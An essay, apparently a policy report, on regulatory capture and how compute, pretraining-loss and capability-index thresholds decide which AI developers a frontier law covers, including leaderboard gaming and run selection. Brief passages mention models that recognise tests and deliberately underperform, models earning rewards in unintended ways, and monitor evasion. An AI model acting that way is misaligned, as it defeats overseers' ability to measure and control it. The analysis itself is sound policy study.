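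Wei and colleagues include two other practices under this heading. Companies can set the agenda, for example by persuading officials that the problem lies with businesses that use AI models rather than those that build them. They can also submit more material than officials have time to read. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, analysed information capture in a 2010 article that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites.

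In cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, another legal scholar, argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social circle, and people of higher status. An official may not notice this. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies set out to shape officials' views for private gain and the public was worse off as a result. A general change in intellectual fashion doesn't qualify, even if companies profit from it.

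### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too readily, and they set three tests for anyone who does. The accuser must describe the public interest specifically enough that others could prove the description wrong. The accuser must also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move.

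Many famous examples of capture fail these tests. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the act's commission could be made useful to the railways and would increasingly take their view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

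A benefit to the industry isn't enough to show capture, although Stigler held that one should deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Almost any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Companies may gain because a regulator made a mistake, by coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

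The public interest is the hardest part to identify. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could look for it in the statutes a legislature has passed. This works fairly well where a regulator changes a threshold under an existing law. For example, one can ask whether a new figure from the European Commission identifies the most advanced models, which the AI Act targets, better or worse than the old one. It doesn't work where the legislature changes the threshold, because the new statute would then be judged against itself.

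Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it would be better to abolish the regulation or start again. A threshold that lobbying has pushed somewhat too high may still cover the most dangerous models, and repealing it would leave nobody covered. Carpenter and Moss concede that their tests may miss real cases, because companies rarely document an intention to harm the public.

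### What 17 interviews found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, with three from the EU and one from the UK. The researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

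In each interview, the lead researcher asked about the proper goals of regulation and what companies wanted, then showed the interviewee a table of channels for influencing policy and asked which mattered most at the time. The team coded the transcripts and counted how many interviews mentioned each channel.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem; promote their own standards and measures | 15 |
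| Advocacy | Lobby and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or hospitality | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the work of standards bodies | 1 |
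| Information overload | Swamp officials with submissions | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

*How often experts named some of the main channels of influence, from Wei and colleagues.*

Most of those interviewed did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said companies had no such aim yet because they had not found a way to sell their products profitably. That reason no longer applies to at least one company, Anthropic, which had reported two profitable quarters by September 2026. Another thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that already keeps small companies out.

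The figures record what a small group of experts believed in early 2024, not whether any company changed a policy or whether the public was worse off as a result. The interviewees saw a list of channels before answering, which may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also show how hard Carpenter and Moss's first test would be to meet in AI, since the experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

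Interviewees said companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

### Four ways to capture a threshold

A company can escape a law's duties by getting the regulator to raise the threshold above its models. Suppose three developers have models at 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 operations and a fourth has one at 3 × 10^26. The three smaller developers lobby together, and the regulator moves the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The new threshold is suspicious if it fits the companies' models better than the official reason. If the regulator says it is keeping up with the frontier, we would expect a threshold near 3 × 10^26 rather than just above the lobbyists' models. But the regulator may have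 tested the three models and found them harmless, in which case the new threshold is right. Test results from before the decision would show whether this happened. In the EU, France and Germany wanted to help local firms, and Yoshua Bengio was concerned that the figure was outdated. Either reason could have led to the same new threshold.

A company that can absorb the cost of compliance may prefer a lower or more complicated threshold because it hurts rivals more, creating what Stigler called a barrier to entry. Duties that cost $5 million a year would take 0.05% of a $10 billion company's revenue and 10% of a $50 million company's. Extra conditions and exceptions also favor large companies, which already employ lawyers who can interpret them. If capture were behind a change, we would expect large developers to ask for it, small ones to oppose it, and no new danger to explain it. But there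 may well be a new danger, since training keeps getting more efficient, and that would give even a regulator with no interest in who wins the market reason to lower a compute threshold.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepts that a rule can both improve safety and protect large firms, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The financial reforms of 2010 made banking safer, but the cost drove out many smaller banks. A fall in the number of competitors is therefore weak evidence of capture.

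Instead of arguing about the number, companies can press for a test that suits them. Imagine two benchmarks of hacking skill, each with a threshold of 55. Developer A's model scores 62 on one benchmark and 48 on the other, while developer B's model scores 48 and 62. The models are about equally capable, but the regulator's choice of benchmark determines which company is covered. It would look bad if developer A had proposed the benchmark on which its own model scores 48. It may also have proposed the only benchmark that anyone had built carefully, because companies employ many of the people who know how to build one. The regulator could protect itself by running every model on several tests of the same skill before choosing. (A developer that tunes its model to a test already in use is gaming the test, which is a separate problem.)

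Delay is harder to detect because it leaves no new rule to examine or challenge in court. It leaves only a missed review, another request for study, or a record of meetings with companies that are content with the old number. An understaffed agency leaves the same evidence. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, the US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they liked the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, broad public support, or political institutions that make any change difficult.

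The European Commission's failure to update its figure hurts the companies that France and Germany wanted to help, so it is poor evidence that those companies captured the Commission. The delay might suit larger developers that were covered from the start and want their rivals covered too, but showing capture by them would require proof that they asked for the delay.

### Capture by others

Most writing on capture is about companies, but Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" only as shorthand. Labour unions or activists may care more than the public does about some outcomes, such as safety or the environment, and may shape regulation to favour those outcomes. An advocacy group devoted to preventing AI catastrophes could persuade a regulator to adopt a threshold so low that it burdens thousands of harmless developers. The group might sincerely believe that this serves the public. A charge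 of capture against the group must meet the same tests as one against a company, including evidence that the lower threshold does more harm than good.

Politicians have interests of their own. A government could raise a threshold to spare a national champion, or choose a measure that singles out a company it dislikes. Simeon Djankov and other economists concluded in 2002 that strict rules on starting a business mainly benefit politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss object that the study considered only two possibilities, good regulation and captured regulation, when most real cases fall between the two.

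An agency may want a low threshold because covering more developers would justify a bigger budget, or a high one because it lacks the staff to supervise the developers it already covers. It may also avoid raising a threshold because officials expect blame if a newly exempt company causes a disaster. These motives can distort a threshold even if no company is involved. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the result would be a failure of regulation rather than capture by the industry.

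### Silicon Valley Bank

In US banking, a threshold moved after lobbying, and a bank below the new threshold later failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to show in regular stress tests that they could survive a severe recession, and they faced tighter rules on holding cash and assets they could sell quickly.

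Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion in assets in 2015. That year its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the threshold. He argued that banks like his did not endanger the financial system, and that the stricter rules would leave them less money to lend to innovative companies. The bank also paid lobbyists in Washington.

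In May 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. It left the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, free to apply the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed used this discretion in 2019 to give most of those banks lighter requirements. Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $50 billion in 2017 and roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, from about $71 billion to $211 billion.

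The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Three days later Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, requested a review of the failure, covering both the rules for such banks and the Fed's supervision of them. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results in April. The first finding was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. The review also found that Fed supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about those they did find. Bank Reg Blog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Barr's fourth finding,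 that the change in policy had impeded supervision by "reducing standards". PBS NewsHour's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) summarised the causes as extremely poor management, weakened regulations and lax supervision. Barr's cover letter also set out changes the Fed should make to its rules and supervision, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023).

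The case for the old rule is that it would have made the bank hold more assets it could sell quickly. The Fed's staff estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the earlier liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. To comply, it would have had to change its balance sheet before the run. It would also have faced the Fed's stress tests sooner than 2024, when its first was due under the lighter rules.

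Barr acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. The liquidity rule was designed for deposit losses over 30 days, but this bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day. The stress tests of the time mostly modelled recessions in which interest rates fell, so they would probably have missed the risk that sank the bank. Supervisors had also found serious problems and not forced the bank to fix them, and a lower threshold would not have made them act. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, agrees that managers and supervisors failed, but it names inflation and the Fed's own monetary tightening as the third key factor, while the Fed blamed the 2018 reform. Barr's explanation is convenient for the Fed because it points to a law that Congress passed and rules that his predecessor wrote, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it wrong.

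Silicon Valley Bank's intent and action are on the record, but it is much less clear that they caused the change. It was one of many banks that asked for a higher threshold, and respected critics who took no part in the campaign also thought $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led bank supervision after the crisis, suggested $100 billion in 2014. That criticism doesn't explain why Congress went to $250 billion, or why the Fed then chose lighter rules for banks above $100 billion, the range Silicon Valley Bank was in when it failed. The evidence makes corrosive capture plausible for this upper range, but it doesn't separate the influence of lobbying from a sincere belief among lawmakers and officials that mid-sized banks were safe.

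### The charge against Anthropic

In late 2026, accusations of regulatory capture are central to the US debate on AI. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress and mentioned that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of capture.

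On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The government could also block training or releases.

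David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that the duties are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models. He wrote that the duties would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His conclusion also depends on the law applying to those small models and on Anthropic wanting it to.

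Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how carefully companies build it, and that commercial competition pushes them to be less careful. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less cautious rival, so he thinks only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. If he is right, a rule that binds Anthropic's competitors benefits the public for the same reason it benefits Anthropic.

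By Carpenter and Moss's tests, Sacks can so far allege only attempted capture, because Congress has not passed the plan and so no policy has shifted. Wei and colleagues caution that accusations made during a debate can be premature, and they doubt the sincerity of some accusations that serve the accuser's own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups would gain from lighter rules. This doesn't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's commercial position doesn't refute Amodei's.

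Anthropic has a motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, however genuine Amodei's concern. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei, and Microsoft's head of AI said that week that there was no path forward without regulation. Stigler would have expected the leading companies to agree on rules that protect them, but they would also agree if they had all seen the same danger.

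Some of Amodei's proposals seem to be against Anthropic's interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses passages in which Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Yet a large company can follow many different state laws more easily than a start-up can, so his position on state law is also consistent with Sacks's theory.

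Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly inadequate. Such a short wait requires little sacrifice from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of the company's sincerity. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also finds the plan too weak and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which would raise their competitors' costs but not their own. If Häggström and Lifland are right, a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practices could be too weak to make AI safe and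 still burden smaller companies, a possibility Sacks does not raise.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but the company's October draft bill proposed 10^25. The lower figure suggests that Anthropic was not trying to escape regulation, but a company that wanted to burden rivals would also choose it. Sacks's argument would be much stronger if every developer above 10^25 had the same duties. If the expensive duties applied only to developers with billions of dollars in revenue or AI spending, as some do in the FRONTIER Act, most of the businesses he has in mind would be exempt.

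Whether the law covers a developer can also depend on how it counts the computation behind a custom model. Suppose a bank adapts a free model whose original developer used 10^26 operations. If the law adds the original training to the small amount of computation the bank uses, the bank becomes a covered developer. If it counts only the bank's computation, the bank falls far below the threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. A legislature that took this worry seriously would cover more small developers, which would add to the costs that Sacks complains about.

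Congress could ask for an estimate of how many companies the bill would cover at each threshold and what each would pay. If it passes a law, researchers could compare how many new developers appear just above and just below the threshold. These figures would test Sacks's claim about costs, but not his claim about intent. Testing intent would require knowing what Anthropic asks for in private, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. If Anthropic lobbied against an exemption for small developers whose models pose no serious risk, Sacks would have the evidence his charge now lacks. If it lobbied for that exemption and for duties that its own models would have to meet first, the charge would be hard to sustain, even if some small companies ended up paying more.

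## How far does the choice of measure decide who is covered?

Lawmakers who debate whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations have already made a larger decision to measure compute. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about what a limit on frontier AI should measure instead, and each released internal data. According to these data, the measures would cover very different sets of models.

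### A limit based on pretraining loss

The exchange began on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The average loss over a long text measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. Raising *e* to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token.

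GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.5, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He meant the limits as an industry standard rather than a law, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

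Loss has advantages over compute. If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the operations, its model still has a loss of 0.70, so better pretraining methods don't exempt the model from a loss threshold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can also measure loss before the later stages of training begin.

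*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, so if a regulator reviewed its threshold every two years, the whole fall could happen between reviews.

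### Similar loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest set of his figures.

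Suppose one regulator covers every model with a loss below 0.89 and another covers every model with an index score of at least 140.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Loss below 0.89 | Index of 140 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Exempt | Exempt |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Covered | Exempt |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Exempt | Covered |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Exempt | Covered |

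*How two invented thresholds would treat four OpenAI models, using Kaplan's figures as Faisal reports them.*

Three of the four models are covered by one regulator but not the other. The first regulator can't fix this by changing its loss threshold. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so any threshold that covers o3 also covers GPT-4.5, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. It would also cover GPT-4o, because the losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by no more than 0.002. The second regulator could cover o3 alone by moving its threshold to 145.

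Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from reasoning.

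Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably powerful, but a model with a higher loss may be too, so a regulator can't safely use loss alone to exempt anyone.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a loss limit would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's public capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. A model held at the limit would therefore gain 20 points in about three years. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading closed models, especially once a limit has pushed companies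 to put all their effort into later training.

Kaplan also worries that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will scale up reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

A model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developer never intended. Companies could also spend the waiting period finding better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit lifts. These dangers are predictions, since nobody has tried such a limit. Pachocki's text allows for a response to them, because it refers to "other measurements" besides perplexity. Ivanov adds that halving the rate of progress might be worthwhile, or even about right.

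Both men work for companies that the limit would bind, and each favours a measure his own company already tracks privately. Which company would reach a given limit first depends on how much each relies on pretraining, and outsiders can't work that out from curves drawn on different scales. Kaplan's main argument is harder to dismiss as self-serving because it rests on loss figures that OpenAI published, although the capability scores come from Anthropic.

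### Whose text, and whose tokens?

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, and Anthropic measures it on a different codebase. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company would be scoring itself on material nobody else can see.

Even if developers are tested on the same text, the way their software splits it into tokens can affect who is covered. Suppose developers A and B have models that predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90, while B's splits it into 1,200, for an average of 0.75. A rule that halts training once the average falls below 0.80 would stop B but not A. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic is in B's position, because it uses many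 more tokens per word than OpenAI. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that it is easy to adjust for tokens, since a regulator can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim complains that a rival shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair.

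The text chosen for measuring loss could also favour some developers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare their experimental models by loss on one fixed dataset, because they had trained the models on different data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well without necessarily being better at anything else. Ivanov's results are more reassuring, because his main finding barely changed when he measured loss on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other texts.

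Developers could also raise their models' loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a company could easily worsen its model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most plausible measures, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset. The law would have to forbid that sabotage, and someone with access to the raw model would have to check for it.

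### How an index turns benchmarks into one score

Kaplan would rely on a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Faisal. He would also check whether a model can slip past the systems that watch it, and track how far AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks, using the statistical method of Ho and colleagues. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

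1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50% and a model with a capability of 150 should score 73%. In practice, the computer starts from the known scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models that never took the same test can be compared, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

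The choice of benchmarks still matters, because most models are better at some things than others. Suppose a model's capability is 156 based on coding results alone and 144 based on visual reasoning results alone. If a regulator weights the two skills equally, the model scores 150. If coding counts three times as much, it scores 153, and if visual reasoning counts three times as much, it scores 147. With a threshold of 150, the weights determine whether the law applies. Epoch AI's method isn't a simple weighted average, but a skill with many benchmarks in the collection will usually affect the result more than a skill with few. Adding ten coding tests can therefore change which developers the law covers, even if nobody describes it as a decision about coverage.

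The scale is a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the organisation set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, and plans to keep those values roughly the same as it adds benchmarks. It also planned to let users who disagree with its selection of benchmarks choose their own. Researchers can use several versions of an index, but a law must specify one version and who may change it. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI later changed its scoring rule to use each model's best result across all settings. If a legal threshold had depended on the index, a developer could have crossed it because of that change, without changing its model.

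The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. A threshold of 155 would fall inside that interval, so a regulator could not tell from the data which side the model was on.

Anthropic's version of the index is harder to check than the public one. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the summary page *Epoch AI*. Kaplan's preferred measure therefore shares a weakness with Pachocki's, because both rely on the company scoring itself on private tests. The public index doesn't fully solve this, because the benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself have no results for models that companies use only internally. Kaplan proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the numbers.

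### Abilities that are hard to test

An index can include only what somebody has managed to test. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR updated the organisation's best-known measure, which ranks tasks by how long they take people and shows how long a task a model can complete. The update added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had to estimate how long these would take, because paying skilled people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

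Models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check, such as programming, but were weaker on work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human graders have to mark such answers, and they may disagree. A regulator will be tempted to leave these tasks out, but then the threshold would mostly reflect skill at coding and mathematics and could miss the point at which a model becomes good at choosing research directions. That matters a great deal if the law is meant to catch AI that can improve itself.

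Measuring that purpose directly brings back the dependence on companies. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redaction also means that a rival who lost a dispute over such a threshold couldn't examine the evidence. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

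Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape such a rule, so they would rather count some harmless activity than miss real capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but the company would then have no reason to shift compute towards safety.

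### When developers help shape the test

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

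Testing many versions can raise a score even when no version is better than the rest. If 27 equally good models each take a noisy test once, the highest score will average about two standard deviations above their true ability.

The large companies also received more data. Google and OpenAI obtained an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows what a company could gain by training on the data, but doesn't establish that any particular company did so.

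The leaderboard's organisers disputed the findings. They said that any company could submit models for testing before release, that they listed only the version a company released, and that a company which chose to submit fewer models had not been treated unfairly. Singh and colleagues had found no guarantee that the listed version matched the one available to the public. Several of Singh's team had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team disclosed that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

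*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats Chatbot Arena and leaderboards run by companies such as Scale AI as private evaluation, because outsiders can't see part of how they produce their scores.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, raised a different concern because OpenAI had funded its creation and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI, which created it, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, acknowledged in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open, above all with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems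 from OpenAI to check the results.

The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have given its model more computation or used a different selection of problems, so the gap between the two results isn't evidence of cheating. But a regulator with a threshold of 20% would have reached opposite conclusions from them.

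### One run or ten

A company wants a high score on a leaderboard, but it usually wants a low one when a legal threshold decides whether it is covered. It could then use the private testing that Singh and colleagues describe and report its lowest score instead of its highest.

Suppose a law covers models that score at least 150 on a capability index, and a model's true score is 151, so the law should apply to it. Test results vary from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the true score, so a single run comes out below 150 about 31% of the time. If the developer does ten independent runs, all ten reach 150 only about 2.5% of the time (0.69^10), and the lowest averages about 148. At least one run falls below 150 the other 97.5% of the time, so a developer that may choose which run to report will almost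 always escape the law.

The opposite rule, under which a single result of 150 or more is enough to cover a model, would wrongly cover one with a true score of 149 in 97.5% of cases after ten runs. The rule therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to report all of them. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.63, and the model with a true score of 151 falls below the threshold about 6% of the time.

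The rule must also set who bears the burden of proof when doubt remains. If the law covers a model only when the regulator is 95% confident that it exceeds 150, the average of ten runs must reach about 151.04, and the model in the example is covered just 47% of the time. If the law covers a model unless the developer can show with 95% confidence that it is below 150, the same model avoids coverage less than 0.1% of the time. The burden of proof matters most for a rule that blocks a release, because it could decide whether a company can sell its product.

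More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for tests that fail to bring out what the model can do. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* separates results obtained with little effort from those obtained after improving the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. If a weak set-up lowers the example model's score by five points, its results will centre on 146, and ten runs will only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. The rule must therefore specify how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, including the tools and computation it may use. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which repeated runs won't correct.

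## When is a changed threshold unfair to a developer?

A developer newly covered by a changed threshold will usually call the change unfair, whether or not anyone captured the regulator. The developer may mean that the law treats a similar rival better, that it had no warning, that the duties cost too much for the risk they reduce, that the regulator didn't listen to its side, or that the regulator wrote the rule to target it. These complaints need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

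### Five complaints

A law treats developers unequally when it puts different duties on those whose models pose the same risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, while California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A university's model could be just as dangerous as a company's. Identical duties can also be unfair. If a start-up and a large company release equally dangerous models, complying with the same duties may cost the start-up a quarter of its revenue, and it will complain that the burden is disproportionate.

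A developer lacks fair warning if, when it made decisions it can't reverse, it couldn't have known that a rule would apply. Both sudden changes and vague definitions cause this. *Legal Considerations* warns that companies unsure of a law's scope may do more than it requires out of caution, or do too little by accident and be punished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition doesn't have to be revised as AI improves, but a developer starting a six-month training run can't know what its rivals will have released by the time the run ends. A fixed number gives better warning but treats developers less equally. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, an efficient new model trained with 9 × 10^25 is exempt, while a weaker old one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is covered.

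A burden is disproportionate if the duties cost more than the harm they are likely to prevent. Suppose 40 developers have models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only one of the models can break into well-defended networks. A general threshold of 10^25 would also burden the 39 developers whose models can't. If the regulator designates only the dangerous model, as the European Commission can, the burden matches the risk much better, but the developer will say the regulator singled it out.

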